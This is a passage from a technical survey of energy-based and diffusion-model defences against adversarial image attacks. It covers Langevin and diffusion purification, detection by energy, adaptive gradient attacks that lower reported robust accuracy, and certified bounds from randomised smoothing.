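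This is good evidence that the energy is sensible around each photograph, but weaker evidence that energies are comparable between different kinds of image. Langevin sampling rarely moves from one kind to a very different one, and Nijkamp and colleagues accept long runs as approximately converged even if they stay in one region. If the model gave all lorries an energy 50 units too high, every run that started from a lorry could still produce realistic images of lorries.

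That error would make a detector unreliable, since it applies one threshold to every kind of image, but a purifier could tolerate it because it only follows the energy near its input.

### Learning the gradient without sampling

Langevin sampling takes most of the computation in training, and the shortcuts used to speed it up cause most of the problems above. Score matching avoids this sampling by fitting the score, the gradient of the log density with respect to the image. For an energy-based model, the score is −∇ₓU(x), which doesn't depend on Z. The true score of the data is unknown. The original form of score matching avoids needing it by using second derivatives of the energy, but these take too much computation for images with thousands of values.

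Denoising score matching needs only first derivatives. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a clean image x, giving a noisy image x̃, and trains the network to recover the noise:

minimise 𝔼‖∇ₓU(x̃) − (x̃ − x)/σ²‖²

For example, suppose σ is 0.1 and noise changes a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.58. The target for that pixel is 0.08/0.01 = 8. The energy should rise in the direction of the noise, so a step that lowers the energy removes some of the noise.

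Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the network can't recover the noise exactly. Its best prediction is the average of the possible noise values, weighted by their probability. This average gives exactly the score of the noisy images' distribution, not the clean images' distribution.

A smaller σ brings the two distributions closer together but makes training harder. The targets are mostly random and have a typical size of 1/σ, so reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes them ten times as large. Song and Kingma show that the variance of the loss grows without limit as σ approaches zero. They also describe how to reduce this variance by subtracting a random quantity whose average is known to be zero.

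The noise level also determines how far the training examples are from clean images. In 3,072 dimensions, the Euclidean length of Gaussian noise is nearly always close to σ√3072, or about 55σ. With σ = 0.25, nearly all the training examples are about 14 away from their clean originals. An attacked image is at most 1.74 away, so the network has almost no training examples at that distance and has to extrapolate.

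With σ = 0.03, the noisy training examples are about 1.7 from the clean images, almost as far as the largest 8/255 perturbation. This should make the score far more useful for removing small perturbations. However, an attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation, while the training noise points in random directions. A score learned at this noise level is also unreliable far from the data, where there are no training examples. Training at many noise levels covers the whole range of distances, and diffusion models are built on this idea.

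Score matching has another weakness for detection. As Dai and Du point out, it uses only how the density changes within each region. If the data form two widely separated clusters, the score inside each cluster is almost the same whether the first holds 50% or 90% of the data, so training gives almost no information about which cluster should have the lower energy. As with Langevin training, the energy may be accurate around each image but still be a poor basis for a single threshold.

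### Do attacked images have higher energy?

Hill and colleagues found that attacked images tend to have "marginally higher energy" than natural ones under their two-phase model, which they take as evidence that attacked images are improbable. They use the comparison to explain why their purifier works and don't report a detection rate. Because the difference is marginal, the two distributions probably overlap heavily, so any threshold that caught most attacks would also reject many clean images.

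This separation is much weaker than the one PixelCNN achieved against oblivious attacks. A likely reason is that PixelCNN penalises small irregularities between neighbouring pixels, whereas the energy-based model trains on slightly noisy photographs and learns to tolerate such irregularities.

More recent figures seem to show a larger gap. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the energy of each CIFAR-10 image changed under attack. They computed these energies from the outputs of classifiers, including a joint energy-based model (JEM), which is a classifier that also learns to model images.

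| Model | Mean energy difference | Variance | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 10.18 | 3.27 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.30 | 7.28% |
| SADAJEM, a later JEM | 2.66 | 3.83 | 43.64% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 1.46 | 0.83 | 55.08% |

The ordinary classifier has the largest gap, although it never learned what clean images look like. This is probably because of how the energy is defined. Jiang and colleagues plot the energy of an image together with a label, which is minus the classifier's output for that label. If that label is correct, a successful attack raises this energy by definition, because the attack is designed to lower that output. A detector couldn't use this energy because it has no access to the correct label.

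The figures also compare each attacked image with its own clean original. If the differences follow a bell curve, the JEM's mean difference of 5.93 and variance of 7.30 would give the attacked copy the higher energy in about 99% of pairs. But a detector receives only one image of the pair, and clean images vary in energy. When Jiang and colleagues plotted all the energies together, the clean and attacked distributions partly overlapped for the JEMs and overlapped almost completely for the adversarially trained classifiers.

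Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy Based Models*, report state-of-the-art results in recognising inputs from outside the training distribution, as well as robust classification. The out-of-distribution result is encouraging for detection in general, but an image from a different dataset usually differs from the training data far more than an attacked photograph does. The classification result measures whether the model labels attacked images correctly, not whether their energies differ from those of clean images. When Hill and colleagues retested the model, it correctly labelled only 47% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and 32% under a PGD attack on the classifier alone. Its long-run samples were also oversaturated, so its energy does not define a sound probability density.

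How well energy separates unusual inputs also depends on the data. *Revisiting Energy-Based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Niimi, 2026) trained a deep Boltzmann machine, an older type of energy-based model, on ordinary records from two datasets. On network traffic, the model gave a random denial-of-service connection a higher energy than a random normal one 99.5% of the time. On bank records, where the anomalies were customers who had taken up an offer, it ranked the anomaly higher 71.3% of the time. In a preliminary test on the bank data, this result varied from 60.8% to 73.7% when only the size and number of hidden layers changed. Small perturbations designed to cause an error should be harder to detect than these anomalies, and the study's data included none.

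None of these comparisons use inputs adjusted to lower their energy. An adaptive attacker can add λ · U(x) to the attack's objective, as in the joint attack on PixelCNN. The unknown log Z makes no difference because it is the same for every image. Attacks that target the detector's score have evaded both PixelCNN and an energy calculated from a classifier's outputs, so a separately trained energy-based model would probably fail too.

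## Can sampling from an energy-based model remove the perturbation?

Langevin sampling removes most perturbations made by an attacker who ignored the sampler. For several years it also seemed to withstand adaptive attacks fairly well, but in 2026 an attack that used exact gradients lowered one such purifier's robust accuracy to about 6%.

### Many noisy copies of one image

Hill and colleagues place their energy-based model in front of an ordinary classifier. The two networks learn separately from the same clean images. To label an image, the system takes three steps:

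1. Make 150 copies of the image.
2. Run 1,500 Langevin steps on each copy, with a step size of 0.01 and separate noise for every copy.
3. Classify all 150 results, average the classifier's scores for each class, and predict the class with the highest average.

The sampler must run long enough to remove the perturbation but stop before it changes the image's class. With unlimited steps, the result would no longer depend on the starting image, so the perturbation would be gone, but a photograph of a cat might have turned into one of a lorry. In a shorter run, the image moves around within one region of low energy and rarely crosses into another. Hill and colleagues rely on this temporary stability, known as metastability, to preserve the class.

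### How quickly a sampler forgets

A single variable with energy U(x) = x²/2 shows how the forgetting works. The gradient of this energy is x, so with a step size of 0.1, one Langevin step is:

x ← x − (0.1²/2) · x + 0.1 · z = 0.995x + 0.1z

Each step multiplies the starting point's influence by 0.995. After 100 steps, 61% of it remains. After 1,500 steps, about 0.05% remains.

Averaging many runs makes the prediction steadier, but only the sampling steps remove the perturbation. Noise hides the starting point in any single run, but averaging many runs can reveal it. Suppose one input starts at 0 and another, which an attacker has shifted, starts at 1. After 100 steps, the average of 150 copies is about 0 for the first input and 0.61 for the second, with a typical error of about 0.07. After 1,500 steps, the expected averages differ by only 0.0005, far less than the typical error of 0.08.

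How quickly the starting point's influence fades also depends on the shape of the energy. With the smaller step size that Hill and colleagues use, 0.01, the same energy would leave 93% of that influence after 1,500 steps. Reducing that to 0.05% would require an energy that curves 100 times as sharply, which would confine x to a valley about a tenth as wide. A sampler therefore removes a shift across a narrow valley much faster than a shift across a wide one. If clean images form a thin sheet, a perturbation that points off the sheet should fade well before one that runs along it.

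This example has only one valley, so it can't show whether sampling preserves an image's class. Whether it does depends on how slowly the sampler moves between valleys. Suppose cats and dogs occupy separate valleys, with a ridge between them that is 10 units of energy higher than the valley floors. An image on the ridge is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less probable than one on a valley floor, so the sampler seldom crosses. This can also help the attacker, because if a perturbation moves a cat image over the ridge, the sampler will probably keep it in the dog valley.

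Although the energy-based model is trained without class labels, Hill and colleagues found that its low-energy regions matched the classifier's classes well enough for most photographs to keep their labels.

### From ten steps to 1,500

Hill and colleagues measured how accuracy changed with the number of sampling steps, using BPDA combined with EOT on 1,000 test images. With 100 steps or fewer, sampling gave almost no protection. With more steps, robust accuracy rose gradually and levelled off at around 2,000. They chose 1,500 as a compromise between robust accuracy, clean accuracy and computing time.

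Long sampling runs work only if the model keeps photographs realistic throughout. When Hill and colleagues repeated the experiment with their Adam-only model, the images became oversaturated and the classifier could no longer recognise enough of them for the defence to work.

Earlier work had used Langevin sampling from Du and Mordatch's model and from JEM for purification, but with only about ten steps. Hill and colleagues compared these two models with their own under an oblivious PGD attack on each model's classifier.

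| Model | No sampling: clean / attacked | 10 steps: clean / attacked | 1,500 steps: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | 95.3% / 0.0% | 95.9% / 0.0% | 84.1% / 78.9% |
| Du and Mordatch | 47.1% / 32.2% | 48.9% / 36.7% | 48.7% / 37.5% |
| JEM | 92.8% / 9.3% | 90.9% / 12.6% | 75.5% / 23.8% |

Long sampling helped the other two models much less, probably because their long-run samples are oversaturated. Du and Mordatch's defence avoids the oversaturation by keeping each sample close to the input, but Hill and colleagues point out that this also preserves part of the perturbation. They didn't run an adaptive attack on the other two models, partly because sampling from those larger networks takes up to 30 times as long, so the comparison covers only attackers who ignore the sampling.

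### The adaptive attack

In their main test, Hill and colleagues attacked the complete system with BPDA and EOT. The attack took 50 steps per image, averaged each gradient over 15 purified copies, and restarted from five random points. On the whole CIFAR-10 test set, the defence had 84.1% clean accuracy and 54.9% robust accuracy.

Among the adversarially trained networks listed for comparison, Madry and colleagues' network scored 45.8% and the best scored 62.5%. The purifier also did better than two networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks against medium or large ℓ2 perturbations, probably because the purifier never trained on attacks in either norm.

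In these tests, one pass over the test set took about two and a half days on four graphics cards. The defence is also slow in ordinary use. On one of those cards, 1,500 steps took about 13 seconds for 100 images, so purifying 150 copies of a single photograph would take about 20 seconds.

Hill and colleagues also argue that an evaluator should average many runs before declaring an attack successful. Suppose a random defence mislabels a certain clean photograph in 5% of its runs. An evaluator who checks a single run after each of 50 attack steps would see at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, even if the attack had no effect. In their experiments, some images received different labels between trials when about ten runs were averaged, but consistently received the right label with 150.

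Their evaluation therefore first checks the 15 copies from the attack. If their average gives the wrong label, the evaluator purifies 150 new copies and counts the attack as successful only if that average is also wrong. This is a fair test of a system that averages 150 copies for every image it labels. If the owner uses only one copy to save time, the random errors that the evaluation excluded will occur.

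### Stability for a few thousand steps

Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) made the training easier in *EBM Life Cycle* by no longer requiring samples to stay realistic indefinitely. A purifier that runs for 1,500 steps needs an energy function that keeps photographs realistic for only slightly longer than that.

They again keep a bank of sampled images and run about 100 Langevin steps on a batch at each update. Each image returned to the bank has a 5% chance of being replaced by a new one from an existing GAN. An image therefore goes through about 2,000 steps on average before replacement, and the model learns to keep images realistic for roughly that many steps. Much longer runs may still produce unrealistic images, so the model's energy need not define a sound probability density.

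On CIFAR-10, the new model reached 56.7% robust accuracy under BPDA and EOT, about two points more than the earlier one, but clean accuracy fell to 79%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the same approach reached 68.4% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and 200 sampling steps. *EBM Life Cycle* describes this as the first defence of its kind on ImageNet. The result shows that a purifier can work without a valid density, but the robust figures again depend on BPDA.

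### Noise first, then a few steps

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, replaced the long run with a much shorter procedure. They train a network to estimate the score by denoising score matching at many noise levels. To purify an image, they add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and then repeatedly move the image in the direction of the score:

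x ← x + α · s(x)

Here s(x) is the estimated score and α is a step size that the purifier sets by measuring how quickly the score changes nearby. The purifier takes at most ten steps and adds no more noise during them. It repeats the procedure with ten different draws of the initial noise and averages the classifier's probabilities.

The initial noise partly masks the attack, because the noise vector is about eight times as long as the largest 8/255 perturbation. It also turns the input into the kind of noisy image the score network was trained on.

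More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture:

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Oblivious PGD | BPDA and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.4% | 66.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 93.1% | 87.1% | 41.1% |
| 0.15 | 90.4% | 86.3% | 57.7% |
| 0.25 | 86.1% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
| 0.40 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 69.7% |

Results from an oblivious attack would have favored a noise level of 0.10, but the adaptive attack more than halved the accuracy at that level. Yoon and colleagues chose 0.25 and reported a robust accuracy of 69.7% after a longer, 100-step attack.

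The paper's own results gave some reason to doubt that figure. Averaging the attack's gradient over 50 noise draws instead of 15 lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 67.6%, so the attack with 15 draws was not at full strength. Without the initial noise, accuracy was 76.9% under BPDA but 47.6% under SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients. BPDA was therefore evidently giving the attacker poor directions.

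Croce and colleagues noticed that BPDA wasn't necessary, because the purifier consists of a few passes through ordinary networks and an attacker can compute its gradient directly. They ran ten steps of an improved version of PGD, averaged over 200 noise draws, and robust accuracy fell to 33.7% on 1,000 images. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) also attacked the purifier with direct gradients and measured 33.48%. Since the two results agree, a mistake in one test is unlikely to have caused the drop.

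The purifier still provides some protection, since the classifier scores 33.7% under attack with it and 0% without it. But 33.7% is about ten points below the 2018 adversarially trained network's score, and Croce and colleagues found that labelling an image took 176 times as long with the purifier.

Yoon and colleagues also used the score to detect attacks. Attacked images usually have a longer score vector because the network's correction is larger. By purifying only images whose score exceeded a threshold, they raised clean accuracy to 95.7% while keeping 69.9% accuracy under BPDA and EOT. However, the difference in score length did not appear when the attacker also moved the image in the direction of the score. An attacker can therefore evade detection while changing the image's label, as with PixelCNN.

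### Exact gradients through a long run

Attacks using direct gradients had halved the measured accuracy of a purifier with only ten steps, which cast doubt on the 54.9% reported for Hill and colleagues' 1,500-step defence. That accuracy was measured with BPDA, and Croce and colleagues did not test the defence, so nobody knew how far below 54.9% its true accuracy was.

Hill and colleagues suggested that their defence works partly by making attacks hard to compute. They found that their sampler is slightly chaotic, meaning that two nearly identical images drift apart as sampling continues. A small change to the perturbation can therefore have an unpredictable effect on the result. They argue that this is an effective defence against BPDA because the attacker can't obtain informative gradients. An attacker who finds a better gradient can get around this protection.

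Memory was a practical obstacle to finding one, because standard software stores the intermediate results of every sampling step to compute a gradient through the sampler. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) ran out of memory after 150 steps this way. They instead save only the image and the noise at each step, and recompute the rest when the gradient passes back through that step. This roughly doubles the computing time but keeps memory use on the graphics card constant for any number of steps.

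They also had to retrain the energy-based model with a smooth activation function, the function that a network applies between its layers. The one-variable example suggests why. The derivative of a Langevin step is 1 − (τ²/2) · U″(x), where U″ is the energy's second derivative. For U(x) = x²/2, this gives the correct factor of 0.995. For U(x) = |x|, which consists of two straight lines, the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, so the calculated factor is 1 at every step. The gradient then implies that the starting point keeps its full influence, although that influence gradually fades as the sampler crosses the corner.

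Many common activation functions are piecewise linear and produce energies with the same problem. An attacker who computed the exact gradient through the sampler would then get the same gradient as from BPDA with the identity function.

Du and colleagues tested the smooth version on 510 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,500 sampling steps and 100 attack steps. They averaged each gradient over 20 runs and each final prediction over 50. Accuracy on clean images was 84.5%.

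| Attack | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA and EOT | 49.8% | 73.1% |
| Exact gradients and EOT | 6.1% | 41.8% |

The 6.1% comes from only 510 images, so chance could shift it by about two points either way, which is small compared with the 44-point fall. Mitch Hill, who helped design the original purifier, also worked on the new attack.

Averaging over runs raised accuracy on clean images from 75.9% with a single run to 84.5% with 50, but slightly lowered accuracy under the exact ℓ∞ attack, from 8.4% to 6.1%. Du and colleagues explain that averaging makes the final prediction more likely to match the label most runs give, whether or not that label is correct.

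The 6.1% applies to the retrained model, not the original. Du and colleagues re-tested the original and measured 53.5%, apparently with BPDA. This confirms the old result but is no stronger a test. They leave attacks on models with non-smooth activations to future work, but an attacker could compute perturbations on the smooth version and try them on the original. Perturbations often carry over between networks trained on the same data, so the original's true robust accuracy is probably well below 54.9%.

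The result also suggests that after 1,500 steps, a sample still depends on the starting image much more than it does in the one-valley example. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their samples always depend to some extent on the input, and the classifier needs that dependence to recognise the picture. An attacker can also exploit it. The perturbation may push the image into a region that belongs to another class, or it may leave the image in the right region but survive in a form that still misleads the classifier. Du and colleagues' accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations. More steps might help with a surviving perturbation but would not bring an image back from the wrong region.

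### Cleaning poisoned training data

The same sampling may be more useful before a classifier is trained. In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds altered images to the training data so that the classifier learns to make a particular mistake. PureEBM and PureGen use energy-based dynamics to clean such images before training.

The attacker is in a weaker position here because they must release the poisoned images first, and the defender can then choose the energy-based model, the number of steps and the noise. The attacker can't watch the purifier's output and repeatedly adjust the perturbation, as they can when attacking a finished classifier. The computation is also more manageable, because the defender purifies each training image once instead of every input in use. At the speed that Hill and colleagues report, 1,500 steps on one copy of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take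 under two hours on a single graphics card.

Even though the attacker has to commit to the poison first, if defenders all use the same published purifier, the attacker can run it in advance and design poison that survives an average run. The defender also needs clean images to train the energy-based model. If those images are poisoned too, the model may learn the poison as a normal feature of images and leave it in place.

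## Have diffusion models made purification hold up?

Diffusion models have made purification more robust, but much less so than the first results suggested. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, appeared in 2022 with a reported robust accuracy of about 70%. Attacks with better gradients have since lowered that to between 42% and 56%, depending on the attack and the purifier's settings. The best adversarially trained networks reach about 74%.

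### One network, many noise levels

Denoising score matching trains a network to recover the noise in an image at a given noise level. A diffusion model does this at every level, from slight noise to pure noise, using one network that takes the level as an extra input. It therefore learns a set of scores, one for each noise level. Unlike an energy-based model, it outputs the score without first computing an energy.

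The forward process mixes an image x with Gaussian noise z:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z

The number α_t falls from 1 at the start, where the image has no noise, to almost 0 at the last step, where the image is almost entirely noise. The network receives x_t and t and predicts z. Dividing that prediction by −√(1 − α_t) gives the score.

To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and works back through the levels, removing part of the predicted noise each time. The standard sampler, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise after each step. A common alternative, DDIM, can skip levels to save time and can run without adding noise.

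### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start the reverse process from the input instead of from pure noise. DiffPure takes two steps:

1. Add noise to the input with the formula above, up to a chosen time t*.
2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0 and pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

Yoon and colleagues had also added noise first, but their purifier then took a few steps along the score without working back through the noise levels.

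The choice of t* decides how much of the attack and how much of the picture the noise covers. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean ones. Their second theorem limits how far the purified image can end up from the clean original. If δ is the perturbation and the score stays bounded, then with high probability:

‖purified image − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + A(t*)

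The term A(t*) starts at zero and grows with t*, so a small t* protects the content. But neither theorem shows that DiffPure removes a given perturbation. The first applies to whole distributions, not individual images. The bound in the second includes the full norm of the perturbation and is tightest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing.

The denoiser has to remove most of the perturbation itself, because the added noise is too weak to hide it. These models scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so the largest perturbation under an 8/255 limit has a Euclidean length of about 3.5. With 100 of 1,000 noise steps, a common setting on CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 per value and a total length of about 18. Although the noise is more than five times as long as the perturbation, it is spread over 3,072 directions, so along the perturbation's own direction it is typically only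 a tenth as large. Even after 300 steps, which badly degrade the picture, the perturbation is still nearly three times as large as the noise in that direction.

The noise alone therefore can't mask a full-sized perturbation. The denoiser has to remove it, which works only if the perturbation doesn't look like part of a photograph, and an adaptive attacker will search for one that does.

Measurements show the same trade-off between robustness and content. When *ADBM* (2024) tested DiffPure with exact gradients, increasing the noise steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim tried 30 to 300 steps. Clean accuracy fell as the steps increased, while robust accuracy peaked at about 200 steps.

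### Why the gradient method mattered

Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy up to 5.44 points above adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points above on ImageNet. Besides using BPDA, they computed a gradient through the whole purifier, which was a stricter test than most earlier purifiers had faced.

Storing every intermediate image would have taken too much memory, so they used the adjoint method. It treats denoising as a differential equation and finds the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction, recomputing the intermediate images along the way. The gradient would be exact with a perfect numerical solver, but real solvers make small errors, so the recomputed images can differ from the ones the purifier produced, which makes the gradient slightly wrong.

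Lee and Kim used a simpler approximation, a shorter version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. This version fits in memory, so they could compute its exact gradient with ordinary backpropagation and use it to attack the full purifier. They also compared direct gradients with BPDA on two other purifiers: GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers its result towards the input, and DISCO, a denoiser that isn't a diffusion model.

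| Purifier | BPDA | Adjoint method | Direct gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | – | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | – | 0.00% |

The adjoint method can even make a harmful defence look useful. When Lee and Kim used adjoint gradients to attack SODEF, another defence that depends on a numerical solver, it scored 57.76%, compared with 53.69% for its classifier alone. With direct gradients, it scored 49.28%, so adding SODEF made the classifier easier to attack.

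DiffPure's measured accuracy also depended on the attack. AutoAttack left it with 63.60% accuracy, nearly 17 points more than PGD with EOT did using the same shortened process for gradients. AutoAttack is unreliable against defences that use randomness, such as DiffPure.

Testing with BPDA also hid a flaw in GDMP. Steering the result towards the input keeps more of the picture but also more of the perturbation. Under direct gradients, GDMP's robust accuracy was 38.44% without steering, 24.06% with steering by squared error, and 6.88% with steering by SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. Under BPDA, all three versions scored about 75%. The SSIM version had the best clean accuracy, so a developer who tested only with BPDA might well have chosen the least robust version.

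On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, DiffPure reached 38.71% robust accuracy in Lee and Kim's test. The best adversarially trained network in their comparison reached 39.11% with the same architecture, but its clean accuracy was 63.86%, compared with 71.48% for DiffPure. This is a much better result for purification than on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet attack took 20 steps instead of 200, so DiffPure's true robust accuracy may be lower.

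Lee and Kim also raised robust accuracy to 55.82% on CIFAR-10 and 42.15% on ImageNet by running the purifier eight times in a row, with little noise at first and more later. Combining DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier did not help. One such classifier scored 69.03% alone, 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 noise steps, and 52.97% behind one with 200.

### Stronger attacks and weaker tests

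In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) attack the intermediate images as well as the final label. They add a loss that pushes the partly denoised images away from their counterparts in the forward process, which makes the model's score estimates less accurate. They report that robust accuracy is more than 20 points lower on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 points lower on ImageNet than under earlier attacks. Du and colleagues later repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with a separate validation step and measured 61.57% robust accuracy, so the original drop may partly reflect random errors counted as successful attacks.

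Two newer evaluations computed exact gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that DiffPure's accuracy fell from a claimed 70.64% to 55.96%, and GDMP's from 90.10% to 40.97%. *ADBM* argues that previous tests either lacked the full gradient or used too few attack steps or noise draws, and it reports 42.16% for DiffPure. The number of denoising steps may explain part of the gap between the two DiffPure results, because Lee and Kim found that more steps can improve robustness.

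Strict testing has become more common. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for example, uses 200 PGD steps, 20 noise draws per step and exact gradients. But weak tests still produce high accuracy figures. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses only 10 PGD steps with 10 noise draws, and reports 91.02% robust accuracy for its own purifier and 85.55% for DiffPure.

In Huang and colleagues' test, DiffPure's accuracy was only about one point lower on attacked images than on clean ones. In *ADBM*'s test, the gap was about 50 points at DiffPure's 100-step setting. Huang and colleagues used a different classifier, CLIP, which matches pictures to text descriptions, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. Without a purifier, the same attack lowered CLIP's accuracy from 94.73% to 2.15%. Since the attack could break the classifier, it probably failed to get a useful gradient through the purifier.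 Huang and colleagues also claim the top robust accuracy on RobustBench, although that leaderboard excludes random defences.

An attacker may not need access to the purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed perturbations against one diffusion purifier and tried them unchanged on eight others, including DiffPure, simple blurring and JPEG compression. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker knew the classifier, which was the same behind every purifier, but the result still suggests that keeping a purifier secret, or switching between several at random, gives little protection.

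*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests diffusion purifiers on web-shop pages viewed by AI agents. An attack that took the defence into account lowered robust accuracy from 45% to 30% for the purifier SSNI and from 25% to 10% for another, DiffCAP. These results are imprecise because they come from only 20 pages, and the interval around SSNI's 30% runs from 10% to 50%. The attack used only two noise draws per step, so a stronger one would probably lower accuracy further.

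### How much of the protection is randomness?

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, varied how much of the noise the sampler replaces at each denoising step. Robust accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily as the amount replaced increased from none to all, and they conclude that more randomness gives more robustness.

Fresh noise may help remove the perturbation, but it may also just make the attacker's gradients less reliable. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes researchers' concern that this second effect gives a false sense of robustness. One way to check is to fix the random numbers and give them to the attacker. In one such test, a DDPM purifier kept 16.8% accuracy and a DDIM purifier kept 4.98%.

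These figures underestimate how well the purifier works in use, because a real attacker can't know noise that the defender draws afresh for each input. But they show that most of its protection depends on the attacker not knowing the noise, since the classifier was almost defenceless when the noise was known, even with a good model of clean data.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses much more noise than DiffPure, both before and during denoising. A correction step keeps the purified image within a ring around the input. The outer edge limits the loss of content so that the picture stays recognisable, and the inner edge keeps the purified image from being too close to the input, which may lie near a decision boundary.

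They report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, about two points above Lee and Kim's figure. Their purifier takes 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's repeated version. But they measured the 44.23% with AutoAttack, which was much weaker than PGD with EOT against DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

### A purifier without randomness

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, remove the randomness so that the defence is easier to evaluate. Their purifier searches near the input for the image that a diffusion-style score model can reconstruct best. With s as the score at noise level σ, the reconstruction error is:

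R(x) = 𝔼‖z + σ · s(x + σz)‖²

If the score recovered the noise perfectly, σ · s would equal −z and the error would be zero. For small σ and an image with d values, the error is approximately:

R(x) ≈ d + σ² · (‖s(x)‖² + 2 · tr ∇s(x))

The squared length of the score is smallest where the density is flat. The last term, the sum of the log density's second derivatives, is negative where the density curves downwards. Minimising both tends to move the image towards a nearby peak of the density. The learned error surface may contain narrow dips caused by mistakes in the network, so the purifier minimises the worst error in a small neighbourhood rather than the error at a single point.

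The purifier estimates the average with a few noise samples, which it fixes in advance and reveals to the attacker. The same input then always gives the same output, and the attacker no longer needs EOT. The distance over which the purifier may search controls a familiar trade-off:

| Search radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
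| 3.0 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

The highest figure would be close to the adversarial-training record, but it comes from the developers' own attack, which used BPDA with the identity function as the substitute. Fixing the noise doesn't make BPDA's gradient accurate. BPDA overstated DiffPure's accuracy by about 35 points and an energy-based purifier's by even more. Both purifiers, like PurSAMERE, change an image over many steps. Running the attack for 200 steps lowered PurSAMERE's accuracy only slightly, to 67.9% on 1,000 images, but extra steps may not help an attacker if the gradient gives a poor direction.

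The comparison with other purifiers is also uneven. Hoang and colleagues list DiffPure at 42.2%, a figure they take from *ADBM*, which attacked DiffPure with exact gradients. An attacker could try the same on PurSAMERE by differentiating through its search. Their paper reports no such attack and no independent test, so 69% is an upper bound and could be far too high. The classifier also trains on purified images, so an owner can't simply put PurSAMERE in front of an existing classifier.

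### A guarantee from the noise

Robust accuracy figures are only upper bounds, but a diffusion denoiser can help establish a lower bound through randomised smoothing. Carlini and colleagues proposed this use in 2022, around when DiffPure appeared.

The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, denoises and classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the label "cat" wins with probability p. An attacker then shifts the image by a Euclidean distance r. In the worst case, the noisy images labelled "cat" all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the shift points straight across it. The probability of "cat" then falls to:

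Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this value is above 1/2, which means that no attack can change the label within the radius:

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.58, slightly more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A radius of 0.5 requires p to be about 97.7%.

The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as a single function of the noisy image and doesn't depend on what either has learned. A denoiser that models clean data poorly would lower p, which shrinks the radius or prevents the system from certifying an image, but it couldn't make a certificate false. A good denoiser helps because ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, and removing the noise raises p.

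The certificate guarantees that the label won't change, but the label can still be wrong. Certified accuracy at radius r therefore counts only the test images that get the right label and a radius of at least r. Because p is estimated from a finite number of runs, there's also a small, known chance that the certificate is wrong.

The number of runs also limits the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ = 0.25. A perturbation within the 8/255 budget can be as long as 1.74, so this system couldn't certify any image against every attack in that budget. More noise would extend the radius for a given p, but it would also destroy more of the picture and lower p.

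The same argument applies to a majority vote over many DiffPure runs. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, DiffPure's noise at 100 steps is equivalent to σ ≈ 0.17. Even if 99% of runs agreed, the guaranteed radius would be only about 0.40, less than a quarter of the length of the largest 8/255 perturbation, and any protection beyond that radius would be unproven.

### Detecting attacks one at a time or in batches

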